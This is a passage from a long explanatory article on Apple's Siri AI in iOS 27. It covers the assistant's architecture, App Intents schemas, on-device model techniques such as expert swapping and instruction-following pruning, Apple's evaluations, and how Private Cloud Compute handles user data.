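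The central claim was much harder to get right. Apple's executives had said publicly seven months earlier that a chatbot was not their goal, but Gurman reported that they were building one, with access to the screen and to Apple's own apps. He was also right that Apple might use Google's servers. He was unlikely to have gotten all of this right by guessing, so his sources clearly knew a good deal about the project.

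The report made two clear errors. The one about iOS 26.4 is most likely there because Apple later changed its plan. Gurman reported the trouble in testing three weeks after his January article. That article was a poor guide for anyone waiting for the features, but it was probably a fair account of what Apple intended.

The error about the app is harder to explain. A change of plan is more likely, because Federighi admitted that Apple wavered over how people should return to old conversations. But he didn't say when, so a source may have mistaken an open question for a decision, which would mean the claim was wrong when Gurman wrote it.

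The claim that Siri would help with coding doesn't count against Gurman, because he didn't make it. The summaries that credited him with it were wrong to do so, even if Siri AI turns out to write good code.

The claim that the rest of iOS 27 would focus on bug fixes seems only partly right. Apple did work on speed, and says that in its own tests apps opened up to 30% faster and new photos loaded up to 70% faster. But it also added substantial features. The headline of the same announcement listed parental controls alongside Siri AI, and the new photo tools can change the apparent position of the camera after a picture is taken. Apple may have added features after January, or Gurman's sources may have known less about parts of iOS 27 that had little to do with Siri.

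Readers could also easily have misunderstood who would get the chatbot. In September it was available only on recent models set to English, in permitted regions, and after a wait, whereas "built into the iPhone" suggests every phone that runs the new software. The hardware limit was fairly predictable because Apple Intelligence had required an iPhone 15 Pro from the beginning, but the waitlist was not, and Gurman mentioned that possibility only in June.

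## How does Siri AI carry out a request?

In the June keynote, Mike Rockwell demonstrated a request that classic Siri could not have handled. According to the transcript *Apple WWDC 2026 June 8* (2026), he asked where a photo on his screen was taken, and Siri identified a beach near Santa Cruz. He asked for his friend Jeff's new address, which Jeff had sent him, and Siri found it. Then he asked for directions "to the arch with a stop at Jeff's", and Siri produced the route.

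The last request contains neither the street name nor the name of the beach, so Siri had to get one place from the photo and the other from Jeff's message, then pass both to a maps app.

### The parts Apple names

Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026), a WWDC talk for developers, names three pieces of software that Siri AI uses to carry out a request: the system orchestrator, the Spotlight semantic index and the App Toolbox. Siri AI also uses onscreen awareness and a source of web answers. The locations in the table come from Apple's June announcement and from the architecture that Tom's Guide saw at the press session.

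| Part | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| System orchestrator | Decides which data, models and app actions a request needs | On the device |
| Spotlight semantic index | Finds the user's own content by meaning | On the device |
| App Toolbox | Finds actions in apps that could serve the request | On the device |
| Onscreen awareness | Identifies what the user is looking at | Probably on the device |
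| World Knowledge Service | Supplies current facts from the web | On servers |

The orchestrator is the least documented of these. Luis A. (2026), a Spanish journalist who covered Apple's technical briefing, describes it as the part that works out which resources a request needs. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* calls it a layer that coordinates data between the index, the screen and the tools inside apps. Neither description makes clear how much a language model decides.

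The orchestrator is on the device, but Apple uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro, on Google's servers, for tasks that need a series of actions. The orchestrator most likely sends the harder planning to a server model and then runs the chosen actions on the phone, though this is an inference.

Federighi said in the keynote that, for questions about the world, Siri gets current information from the web and then uses Private Cloud Compute to write the answer.

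### Finding a message by its meaning

A semantic index can find a message that doesn't contain the user's words. Suppose Anna once wrote, "You have to try Lupa, the carbonara is unreal." An ordinary search for "the restaurant Anna suggested" looks for those words, so it would miss her message, which contains neither "restaurant" nor "suggested".

Apple's developer sessions describe what the index can do rather than how it works inside. The standard method uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network's training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The software turns the request into a vector too, and looks for the stored ones closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

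similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Here is a search with invented vectors of only three numbers, in which the request is (0.8, 0.6, 0.0):

| Stored message | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| "You have to try Lupa, the carbonara is unreal" | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.98 |
| "Restaurant inspection moved to Monday" | (0.5, 0.0, 0.9) | 0.39 |
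| "Can you pick up the kids at four?" | (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.07 |

Anna's message comes first, although only the second message contains the word "restaurant". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and people usually can't say what each one means. Software probably doesn't need a vector for Anna's name, since it can filter messages by their exact recorded sender.

Apple's WWDC session *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* gives a similar example. A user of a sample messaging app asks for "the messages with Flare about movies", and Siri finds messages that mention film titles.

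Apple also rebuilt the index that Spotlight, Photos and Mail use for the 2026 systems. After the update, the device indexes everything already on it, and it adds new content almost immediately. The index only finds the message, so a language model still has to read it and identify Lupa as the answer.

### What app developers have to add

Apple's own apps supply much of the personal data that Siri AI can search. Other developers have to describe their apps to the system through App Intents, a programming framework with three main concepts:

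- An **entity** is a thing in the app, such as a message, a calendar event or a photo.
- An **intent** is an action, such as sending a message, along with the details it needs.
- A **schema** is Apple's standard description of a common entity or action.

Apple has trained its language models on the schemas, so Siri can match both "text Richard" and "let Richard know" to an action labeled with the schema for sending messages. The developer doesn't have to list the phrases people might use. To make content searchable, the developer adds entities to the Spotlight index and marks which properties Siri should search, such as the body of a message.

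Some collections are too large or change too often to index. Apple's session on advanced App Intents features uses a sample music app that indexes its playlists but not its songs. When someone asks for a song, Siri passes the search to the app, which looks through its own library.

If an app does none of this, its content isn't in the index and its actions aren't in the App Toolbox. Siri can still read text on the screen, but only what is visible. In the music app, it could read a list of tracks but not play one, and it might not know the artist if the name wasn't showing. Developers can fix this by linking each item on screen to its entity, so that a request like "Play the third one" works.

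Other apps can't fill the gap either. Apple (2026) told developers at a question session that apps cannot control each other directly and that actions have to go through the orchestrator. For "email my wife this reply", the messaging app exports the reply in a form other apps understand, and the system passes it to the mail app.

### Apps that fit no schema

Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 categories that work with Siri AI, including mail, messages, calendar, notes, photos and maps. Eight more work only in the Shortcuts app, where users build automations. They include web browsers, spreadsheets and word processors, so a developer can't use those schemas to let Siri edit a spreadsheet.

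The list leaves out many apps. In *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes an app for Ohio State University that indexed campus buildings and their accessible entrances. They appeared in a typed Spotlight search, but when the developer asked Siri AI about them, it searched the web or couldn't answer. An Apple employee replied that Siri couldn't read a building's properties to answer unless the developer built an intent for it. The developer had already tried that kind of setup and reported that it didn't work without a schema.

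Apple's engineers seem to have been more optimistic elsewhere. A participant in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* reports hearing them say repeatedly that Siri can find content without a schema but can only take actions that have one. The Ohio State developer's account is better evidence about content because it comes from trying the software. But it describes a test version, and Apple may have improved how Siri finds content since then.

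Apple offers ways around the limit on actions. According to its documentation, any app can let Siri search it or open an item in it. In *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple engineer says an app outside the categories can also offer Siri up to ten of its own actions as App Shortcuts. One participant in the "Confused" thread suggested putting a chatbot inside the app and having Siri send the chatbot instructions, as if it were a contact in a messaging app, but nobody there had tested this.

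At the question session, someone asked why Apple didn't let developers describe their actions in ordinary text, as they can for GPT or Claude. Apple answered that fixed schemas make Siri more consistent, predictable and safe. That is reasonable for actions like deleting an event, where Apple can work out in advance which details Siri needs and how much harm a mistake could do. But fixed schemas also bring back a weakness of classic Siri, which could handle only the domains Apple had thought of. A developer in the same thread pointed out that Apple's own sample code includes a hiking app whose trails don't match any schema.

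Even apps that fit have been slow to reach users. According to Hardy, developers could not start connecting them to Siri AI until the iOS 27.3 test versions, so Siri AI may work with few apps besides Apple's own on the public iOS 27.2.

### The potluck request, step by step

Apple's announcement describes the potluck example, from the friend's text to the recipe in Notes, in one sentence. The steps below add detail from Apple's descriptions of the parts, and the wording of the messages is invented.

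1. **The text arrives.** It reads "Potluck at mine on Saturday! Kevin's making chilli." Spotlight adds it to the index on the iPhone. Apple documents both that Siri can search messages and that the device indexes new content almost immediately.

2. **The user asks, "What should I bring?"** The conversation is open, so onscreen awareness supplies the text about the potluck, as Apple documents. The orchestrator, running on the phone, may also search the index for what other guests have promised. Apple doesn't mention this in its example, but Siri did it in Rockwell's potluck demonstration to journalists.

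3. **Siri suggests three dishes.** A model reads the question and the relevant messages, perhaps with web pages from the World Knowledge Service. This probably happens on Private Cloud Compute, because Federighi gave "brainstorming for a party" as an example of a web-based answer that Siri generates there. If so, the phone has to send the server the question and whatever it needs from the messages. Apple doesn't specify which model answers.

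4. **The user says, "The cornbread. How do I make it?"** The model reads this after the earlier turns, so it can tell which dish the user means and that it is for a group. It then finds or writes a recipe, probably on the same servers. Apple doesn't explain whether the recipe comes from a single web page.

5. **The user says, "Save that to Notes."** On the phone, the App Toolbox identifies an action that creates a note. A model supplies the recipe as the note's text, and the Notes app saves it. Apple documents the toolbox's role and location. It also gives other developers a schema for creating notes, but it is an inference that Apple's own app works the same way.

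Siri probably saves the note without asking first, since a new private note affects nobody else and is easy to delete.

### What remains of intents and slots

Classic Siri would have had trouble with the second step, because "What should I bring?" doesn't name an action or contain any details to put in a slot. The fifth step looks a lot like the old design, since creating a note is an intent, and the title and text are its slots. The resemblance is even clearer in the sample music app. Its timer action takes a duration, an optional label and a setting for sleep timers, and a programmer still has to write the code that starts the countdown.

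The main change is how the software fills the slots. Classic Siri's parser mostly filled them with words from the latest request. In the keynote, Rockwell asked about a concert, learned that tickets required a lottery and said, "Remind me to sign up when the lottery opens." He never gave a date, so Siri had to get it elsewhere, presumably from the web.

Siri AI can also combine actions from different apps in one conversation, whereas classic Siri's classifier picked one domain for each request. This flexibility allows more kinds of mistakes.

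### Where can it go wrong?

Siri could first go wrong by retrieving the wrong content. If the same friends held a potluck last year, the old messages will have vectors very close to the new ones, and Siri could base its suggestions on a guest list from 2025. It could also retrieve out-of-date entries. Apple tells developers to delete an index entry when the user deletes the content, but an app that doesn't could leave a cancelled party in the index.

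Siri can also choose the wrong action, such as making a reminder instead of a note, or the right action in the wrong app. To help it choose, apps can "donate" a record of what someone does in them. If a user often messages Kevin in one app, Siri may use that app the next time they ask to message Kevin. This saves the user from naming the app each time, but Siri's choice is still a guess.

Even when Siri chooses the right app and action, it may fill in the wrong details. It might save the recipe for another dish or message the wrong Kevin. In a developer session, Apple warns that when a user asks Siri to play "the third one", it may ask for clarification or "play something else entirely" if it can't interpret the screen quickly enough.

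These risks add up over a long request. In a hypothetical case where Siri gets each of four steps right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it would complete the whole request correctly only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). This is why a request across several apps is harder to get right than setting a timer.

Classic Siri often failed in a way the user could see, by giving up or showing web links. If Siri AI puts the wrong recipe in a note, the note still looks finished, and the user may not notice the mistake until they need the recipe.

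### When does Siri ask before acting?

Siri asks a clarifying question when it needs more information before it can run an action. For instance, if the user has several contacts with similar names, Siri may show a list to choose from. Apps can add their own questions, but Apple advises developers to use them sparingly because they slow people down.

Any confirmation comes later, when Siri has all the details and is ready to act. Apple tells developers that confirmations protect people from unintended side effects, which it calls "a known risk with Large Language Models". Siri can ask for one automatically when an action, such as cancelling a calendar event, could have a meaningful effect on the user's data or the outside world. It may change a private event without asking, but ask before changing a lunch that other people have accepted.

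Siri relies partly on the app to tell these cases apart. It treats content as private unless the developer has marked it as shared or public, and it may skip the confirmation for private content. If a developer forgets to mark a shared event, Siri could change it for everyone without asking the user to confirm.

Messages get an extra check before Siri sends them. In the *Platforms State of the Union*, Siri twice asked "Ready to send it?" and waited for a yes before sending a message from a sample app. An app that lets Siri send messages must also let it prepare a draft, partly so that the user has something to confirm. Xcode, Apple's programming tool, won't build the app without draft support.

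Apple's rules still leave Siri a lot of discretion, since most of them describe what it "can" or "may" confirm. In Apple's session on schemas, the presenter asks Siri to message a contact in another sample app. Siri sends the message, and the presenter doesn't mention any confirmation. In the keynote, Rockwell has Siri add photos to a shared family album. The transcript contains no question from Siri, though one could have appeared on screen.

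## How do the models behind Siri AI work?

A request like the one about the potluck may use several of the five models in the AFM 3 family. The table gives the uses Apple listed for them in June 2026. All three server models run inside Private Cloud Compute.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | On the device | General text and image tasks |
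| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | On newer devices with more memory | Expressive voices, dictation, other on-device tasks |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not disclosed | Apple's servers | Most work that needs a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Not disclosed | Apple's servers | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not disclosed | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, tasks with many steps |

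Core is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Core Advanced is a sparse model with almost seven times as many parameters, but it uses only a small part of them at once and the rest stay in the device's storage. It accepts text, images and speech, and can answer in text or speech.

### Fitting 20 billion parameters on a phone

A phone can keep a model's parameters in working memory (DRAM) or in flash storage. Working memory is fast, but the operating system and every open app share it. Flash storage, which holds the user's photos and apps, has far more room but is much slower. Language models normally run from working memory because the processor has to read their parameters again for each token.

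A model's size depends on how many bits the software uses for each parameter:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Part of Core Advanced | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 billion parameters | 40 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 4 billion, the most it uses at once | 8 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| 1 billion, the least it uses at once | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.25 GB |

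Apple hasn't published the bit width of its AFM 3 models. Two bits is a reasonable assumption, because Apple (2025) used 2 bits for the previous generation's 3-billion-parameter model and an outside measurement supports it. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, monitored Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro without opening its files and found that it reads its experts from a 4.95 GB file. Spread over 20 billion parameters, that is 1.98 bits each. About 0.67 GB of the model stayed loaded throughout, and if that part is not in the same file, the average rises to about 2.2 bits.

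The supported iPhones have 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories. At 2 bits, the whole model would take up more than 40% of that before the user opened an app, while 4 billion parameters would take up about 8%. On Simon's Mac, Apple's models were using about 2.1 GB two seconds after a long request, roughly a third of it for separate safety models. An open model of the same class, built in the usual way, used about 16 GB. The Mac had 48 GB of memory, so the software may behave differently on a phone.

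### Why not pick new experts for every token?

Many large models already use only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the router may pick any of the experts for the next token.

Apple wanted to leave most experts in flash, but says that flash is too slow for swapping them token by token. Rough arithmetic supports this. If Core Advanced uses 4 billion parameters at 2 bits, and half of them are always in memory (Apple doesn't give the real proportion), each complete change of experts requires reading 0.5 GB from flash. *LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Apple researchers, reports speeds on a laptop with an M1 Max chip of about 6 GB per second for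 long reads, and 1.25 GB per second when the researchers' software fetched small, scattered pieces.

| How often the experts change | Delay per token, long reads | Delay per token, scattered reads |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 83 milliseconds | 400 milliseconds |
| Every 32 tokens | 2.6 milliseconds | 12.5 milliseconds |

At 400 milliseconds per token, the phone could write at most 2.5 tokens per second, slower than most people read. Simon found that Core Advanced picks experts again about every 32 tokens.

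The figures for changing experts at every token are somewhat pessimistic, since a router often picks an expert that is already in memory. *Paging the Experts* (Shams, 2026) measured how much this helps on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, using Qwen3.6, an open model that has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. The model needs eight experts in each of its 40 layers, so each token requires 320 experts, or 540 MiB (about 566 MB).

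Shams set aside a fixed amount of memory for experts and had the software discard the least recently used one whenever that memory was full. With 512 MiB, the software never found a needed expert in memory. There was room for 303 experts, but the model always used at least 312 others before it needed the same one again, and by then the software had discarded it. With 576 MiB, the software found the needed expert 39% of the time. When it discarded experts at random instead, it found the needed one 19% of the time with 512 MiB.

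In short tests, the phone generated 2.2 tokens per second with the smaller allowance and 3.1 with the larger one. In four longer runs, it generated about 1.8 to 2.1 tokens per second and fetched about 320 GB of parameters to write 512 tokens. Shams built this software alone, and a large company could probably make it faster, but it would need to be many times faster to feel like a normal chatbot.

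Still, a phone can run a very large model this way. *Millie 2* (2026) describes one with 177 billion parameters, which takes up roughly 37 to 56 GB depending on the compression. When reading a long prompt, the software takes many tokens through one layer before moving to the next, so they can share the experts it loads for that layer. It can't do this when writing the answer, because each token has to pass through every layer before the model can start the next token.

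Apple overstates the limits of traditional language models when it says they "require all weights to reside in active memory". In 2023, Alizadeh and colleagues had already run models up to twice the size of the available memory. With one model, reading all 13.4 GB of parameters took almost 2.2 seconds per token. They cut this to 0.087 seconds by keeping about half the model in memory, predicting which other parameters they would need, keeping recently used ones and reading in larger pieces.

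The prediction worked because more than 90% of the numbers inside certain parts of those models were zero, so the software could skip the parameters attached to them. Most newer models produce far fewer zeros, so Apple's researchers needed a way to train a model to handle each request without most of its parameters.

### Instruction-Following Pruning

*Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Apple later built into Core Advanced. It lets software drop the parameters that aren't needed for a particular prompt.

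The method works on the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of the parameters. Each layer first combines information from different tokens, then runs every token through one of these blocks. In simplified form, the block computes

F(x) = σ(x W₁) W₂

where *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, W₁ and W₂ are grids of parameters, and σ is a fixed function. The product σ(x W₁) is a long list of intermediate numbers. Pruning multiplies each of them by a mask, *m*, which is 0 for the ones to drop:

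F(x, m) = (σ(x W₁) ⊙ m) W₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position. Wherever the mask is 0, the result is 0, so the software doesn't have to load the matching column of W₁ or row of W₂. In the researchers' 9-billion-parameter model, each layer had 24,576 intermediate numbers and the mask kept 6,656 of them, which left about 3 billion parameters active.

A separate model with 302 million parameters reads the prompt and gives every position a score. The highest scores determine the mask. Hou and colleagues trained the two models together. They first cut ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to choose the mask for predicting the next one. Then they trained the models on several million instructions with answers.

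The table compares the result with dense models of 3 and 9 billion parameters. Higher scores are better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and Arena-Hard tests models on difficult, open-ended requests.

| Test | Dense, 3 billion | Pruned from 9 to 3 billion | Dense, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, average of three tests | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
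| Planning the use of software tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| MMLU | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 15.8 | 18.6 | 24.8 |

Pruning kept most of the larger model's advantage in coding, mathematics and planning, but less than a third of it on Arena-Hard. That is a weakness for an assistant that has to hold open-ended conversations. It matters less for Siri AI if servers handle most of those conversations, as they seem to.

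The pruned model also ran about as fast as the small dense one. It took 5.58 seconds to generate four answers of 100 tokens each, compared with 7.16 seconds for the full 9-billion-parameter model and 28.43 seconds for a mixture-of-experts model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. Choosing and loading the parameters added about 0.1 seconds.

But Hou and colleagues measured these times on an Nvidia graphics card. Loading alone took 0.043 seconds. Flash at 6 GB per second could supply only about 0.26 GB in that time, so the parameters were almost certainly already in much faster memory. The test is good evidence that a pruned model is fast once it has loaded, but it doesn't show how long a phone needs to load it.

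### From the paper to Core Advanced

Apple changed the method for its product. Core Advanced picks whole experts instead of single positions, and it can replace them partway through an answer. Combining Apple's description with Simon's measurements on the Mac, a request runs roughly like this:

1. Safety models screen the request.
2. A small dense block in Core Advanced processes the prompt and picks the experts. The total number of active parameters depends on the feature, and Apple sets it in advance. Voices and dictation use 1 billion.
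3. The device copies any missing experts from flash in blocks of about 295 kilobytes, large enough to avoid the worst delays of scattered reading. They join the "shared experts", which every request uses, and together they form an ordinary dense model in working memory.
4. This model writes the answer. Judging by its name, a tiny draft model guesses a few tokens ahead for the main model to check, which is quicker than writing each one from scratch.
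5. After about 32 tokens, the dense block picks again, and the device swaps only the experts that have changed.

The last step, picking experts again, is important for conversations. Hou and colleagues chose parameters based only on the user's first message. If someone asks about a flight and then wants a poem, experts chosen for the flight question may be a poor fit for the poem. Picking again also helps when a long answer changes subject.

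Hou and colleagues found that prompts on similar subjects used similar parameters, so fewer need replacing when the model switches between them. Computer science questions, for instance, shared more parameters with coding requests than with history or law. Choosing parameters once for a whole type of task usually scored within about one point of choosing them again for each prompt. When a user asks Siri for several edits to the same email, the model may therefore need few new experts after the first request.

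Core Advanced is less flexible than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model because it can't switch experts for a single unusual word. Apple hasn't compared it with such a model of the same size, or with a version that uses all 20 billion parameters, so it's unknown how much this lowers quality.

### The server models

Servers can hold all of AFM 3 Cloud's experts in memory, so the model avoids the flash problem and can choose new experts for every token. Its design, Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts, was introduced with Apple's previous server model. The model consists of several smaller stacks of layers, or tracks, that run side by side and exchange results only occasionally, so the chips spend less time waiting for one another. For the new version, Apple made training more stable and improved the model's ability to recall and reason about information in its input. Both abilities are useful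 when Siri has to find one detail in a long series of messages.

ADM 3 Cloud makes the pictures in Image Playground and Genmoji, Apple's custom emoji. For some photo edits, including changing the camera position, Apple adds an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained for a single job. Apple has published almost nothing about Cloud Pro's design.

### Training and compression

After a shared first stage of training on Google's TPU chips, Apple specialised the five models for different uses, adding speech, image understanding, image generation or reasoning over long inputs, depending on the model. Apple then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning.

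Google's Gemini models supplied some of the training material through distillation. Simon also found that Core Advanced's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Google's open model Gemma 3. A shared vocabulary makes distillation easier because both models assign probabilities to the same list of tokens, but it doesn't show that they share any parameters.

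Apple says the training data came from public information, licensed or purchased collections, open-source data, studies it commissioned or ran, and synthetic data, which is generated by software. It says it didn't use private personal data or records of what users asked its models, and that website publishers can opt out. Apple doesn't say how much data came from each source or name the companies that sold the data.

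The final stage was compression. At 2 bits, a parameter can take only four values. If those are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the software rounds 0.17 down to 0.1 and 0.22 up to 0.3. Rounding billions of parameters this coarsely after training can badly damage a model.

Apple used quantization-aware training to limit the loss of accuracy from compression. During training, the software rounds the parameters each time the model makes a prediction, but keeps the precise values and adjusts those. The parameters can therefore shift to compensate for one another's rounding errors. Apple says the compressed models kept "high accuracy", but it published no scores from before and after compression.

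### What did Apple's own tests find?

Apple had in-house graders compare answers from its new and old models side by side. They judged how well each answer followed the instructions, whether it was true and how well it was presented. For prompts with pictures, they also judged whether the model had understood the image.

| What graders compared | Preferred the new one | Preferred the old one | Remainder | New one's share of stated preferences |
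|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| Core, images | Not given | Not given | Not given | More than 61% |
| Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

The remaining comparisons were presumably ties. Graders preferred Core in less than half of all comparisons, but still almost twice as often as they preferred the old model. Apple's text and image figures can't be compared directly, because the 45.6% for text includes ties in the total and the figure of more than 61% for images leaves them out. Without ties, the text figure is 66%, so Core may have improved slightly less on images than on text.

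In more than half of the image comparisons for Cloud, graders saw no clear difference between the models. When they did choose, they mostly chose the new model.

Graders also scored some answers individually rather than side by side. Cloud's overall satisfaction score was about 36% higher than its predecessor's, and its score for following instructions was 21% higher. Cloud Pro scored about 10% above Cloud for text and 14% above it for both images and mathematics. These gains are relative, so if Cloud had satisfied graders on 70 out of 100 prompts, a 10% gain would mean 77 rather than 80. Apple didn't publish the starting scores, so outsiders can't tell how many bad answers remain.

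Listeners rated Siri's new voices on a scale from 1 to 5. Core Advanced averaged 4.15, compared with 3.87 for the speech system it replaces. On conversational text, it scored 4.24, compared with 3.82. Apple says listeners easily notice a difference of 0.1. These ratings are some of the most useful evidence Apple published, because they cover a feature that people actually use.

In all of these tests, the graders worked for Apple, which doesn't say how many there were, how many prompts they saw or whether they knew which model had written each answer. The models were still in development in June, so the released versions may perform better or worse.

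Apple compared the new models only with its own older systems. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) ran standard knowledge tests on the previous server model. With five worked examples per question, the model scored noticeably lower than in Apple's published results. When asked instead to reason step by step, it scored between the results Apple reported in 2024 and 2025. Either way, it was well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Cloud's win by 64.7% to 8.7% is therefore strong evidence that Apple's models improved, but little evidence of whether they caught up with those competitors.

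In June, Apple promised a technical report with new evaluations and benchmarks "later this summer", but it doesn't seem to have appeared. The previous year's full report (Apple, 2025) came out on 17 July and compared Apple's models with those of other companies. On 25 October 2026, Simon still had to describe Core Advanced using Apple's June announcement and outside measurements, because Apple hadn't published a model card, the usual summary of a model and its performance.

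Simon also gave Core Advanced and three open models the same 20 mathematics problems. Core Advanced came last, but it used only about a third as much energy as the best model. Twenty problems are too few to rank models that are close in ability, but the result fits Apple's advice to app developers to avoid using the on-device model for basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning.

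## What happens to a user's personal data?

The models on Apple's and Google's servers can't answer a question about someone's email unless the phone sends them some of it. Suppose a user asks Siri AI when their mother's flight lands. Going by Apple's June announcement and the privacy terms that Apple dated 14 September 2026, the data takes roughly this route:

1. The Spotlight index finds the airline's email. This search runs entirely on the phone.
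2. If a model on the phone can answer, the email stays there. Otherwise the phone sends the question to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), along with the parts of the email that the model needs.
3. If the answer depends on current facts, such as a delay, Siri also searches the web. Apple covers web searches in separate privacy terms.
4. PCC returns the answer and deletes its copy of the data.
5. The Siri app saves the conversation, and iCloud syncs it to the user's other devices.

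Users can check part of this themselves by turning on the Apple Intelligence Report in the privacy settings and exporting a file of the requests their device sent to PCC, including any that began on an Apple Watch.

Apple may also record the approximate size of each PCC request and answer, the features involved and how long the request took. Apple says these records contain none of the content of the request or answer, and that it doesn't link them to the user's Apple Account.

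Apple keeps much more from classic Siri. According to its February 2026 terms, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company stores transcripts of requests by default for up to two years. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. It may review a small share of them and keep those for longer. PCC's rules may not apply to people with older phones.

### What Siri AI keeps

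Siri's conversation history can last far longer than the copy held by Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*, written during testing, describes a chronological list of the writer's half-formed thoughts and text drafts, synced across their devices.

Adorno (2026) writes in *Apple Keeps Your Siri AI Conversations* that this history stays on the device, but that can't be entirely right if iCloud syncs it. Apple's June announcement describes the syncing as private but doesn't specify whether it uses end-to-end encryption, which would allow only the user's devices to decrypt the history. Apple promised end-to-end encryption for syncing classic Siri's settings, so it may well use it here too. This would matter if a court ordered Apple to hand over someone's conversations.

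Apple doesn't seem to have documented a memory like ChatGPT's, which draws on old conversations in new ones. Siri AI has less need for one because it can look up many personal details again. If a user deletes a conversation about a flight, Siri can still find the airline's email the next time they ask. Deleting the email might not remove the flight details from a saved conversation either, so getting rid of the information may require deleting both.

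The table lists the main controls.

| What the user can do | Where |
|---|---|
| Delete one or several conversations | Siri app |
| Keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever | "Keep Conversations" in the Siri settings |
| Lock the history with Face ID or Touch ID | Long press on the Siri app's icon |
| Stop Siri from learning from an app | "Learn from this App", under App Access in the Siri settings |
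| Keep Siri AI out of an app | "Exclude Apps", from iOS 27.2 |
| Refuse to share requests for training | "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", under Analytics & Improvements |

The lock protects only the saved conversations. Other people who pick up the phone can still use Siri AI, according to Adorno.

The settings for individual apps limit what Siri can reach. In *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever*, Adorno (2026) recommended the "Learn from this App" setting in October, when "Exclude Apps" did not yet exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had campaigned for a simpler control. In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), it warned that Siri's new usefulness came "at the cost of deeper access". Apple had also merged Siri with Spotlight, so swiping down to look for a contact now opened Siri too.

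Apple added "Exclude Apps" six weeks after the public release. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, explains that the group's main concern was secure messaging. Apps with end-to-end encryption let only the people in a conversation read it, but an AI feature may send messages to a server without the user's knowledge. The new setting addresses this only on the user's own phone, so other people in the conversation may still let Siri read the same messages on theirs.

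Turning off all Apple Intelligence features may take longer than it used to. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who reported that iOS 27 had removed the single switch for all of them, so users had to disable each one separately.

### Training on users' requests

Apple said in June that it had not trained AFM 3 on users' private data or requests. On 14 September, it began asking for permission to use some of that material, as Miller (2026) reported that day in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. People who turn on Siri AI now see a screen with two choices, "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now".

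AppleInsider called this a reversal, but Miller pointed out that Apple had already collected the same kinds of data from people who agreed to help improve Siri. Both are right. The kinds of data are the same, but Apple can now use them to train its foundation models.

The new terms also allow "review personnel" to look at the data, and AppleInsider could not tell whether the reviewers were Apple employees or contractors. An earlier version, Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, allowed only Apple employees to access the audio. That version also let Apple store requests that a participating user sent to ChatGPT through Siri.

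Sharing recordings with Apple is optional, but it undoes much of the protection described below. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is supposed to make it technically impossible for Apple's staff to read a request, whereas people who opt in have to trust Apple to handle their recordings properly.

### The five requirements for PCC

Apple set five requirements for PCC when it introduced the system in 2024.

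| Requirement | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data only to answer the request, then deletes it. |
| Enforceable guarantees | Hardware and software enforce the rules, so users don't have to rely on company policy. |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way into a running server, even during an outage. |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the system much more widely. |
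| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and check that the servers really run it. |

Only information that Apple has approved in advance can leave a PCC server through its logs. At an ordinary company, an engineer might switch on detailed logs to find a fault, even if the company has promised not to record what users ask. Non-targetability depends largely on how the system routes requests. Even if attackers controlled one server, they shouldn't be able to direct a particular politician's questions to it.

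### How a phone checks a server

A user can't see what software a distant server is running, so the phone checks before it sends any personal data. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by a security company that studied PCC, explains the main parts of the process. In simplified form, it works like this:

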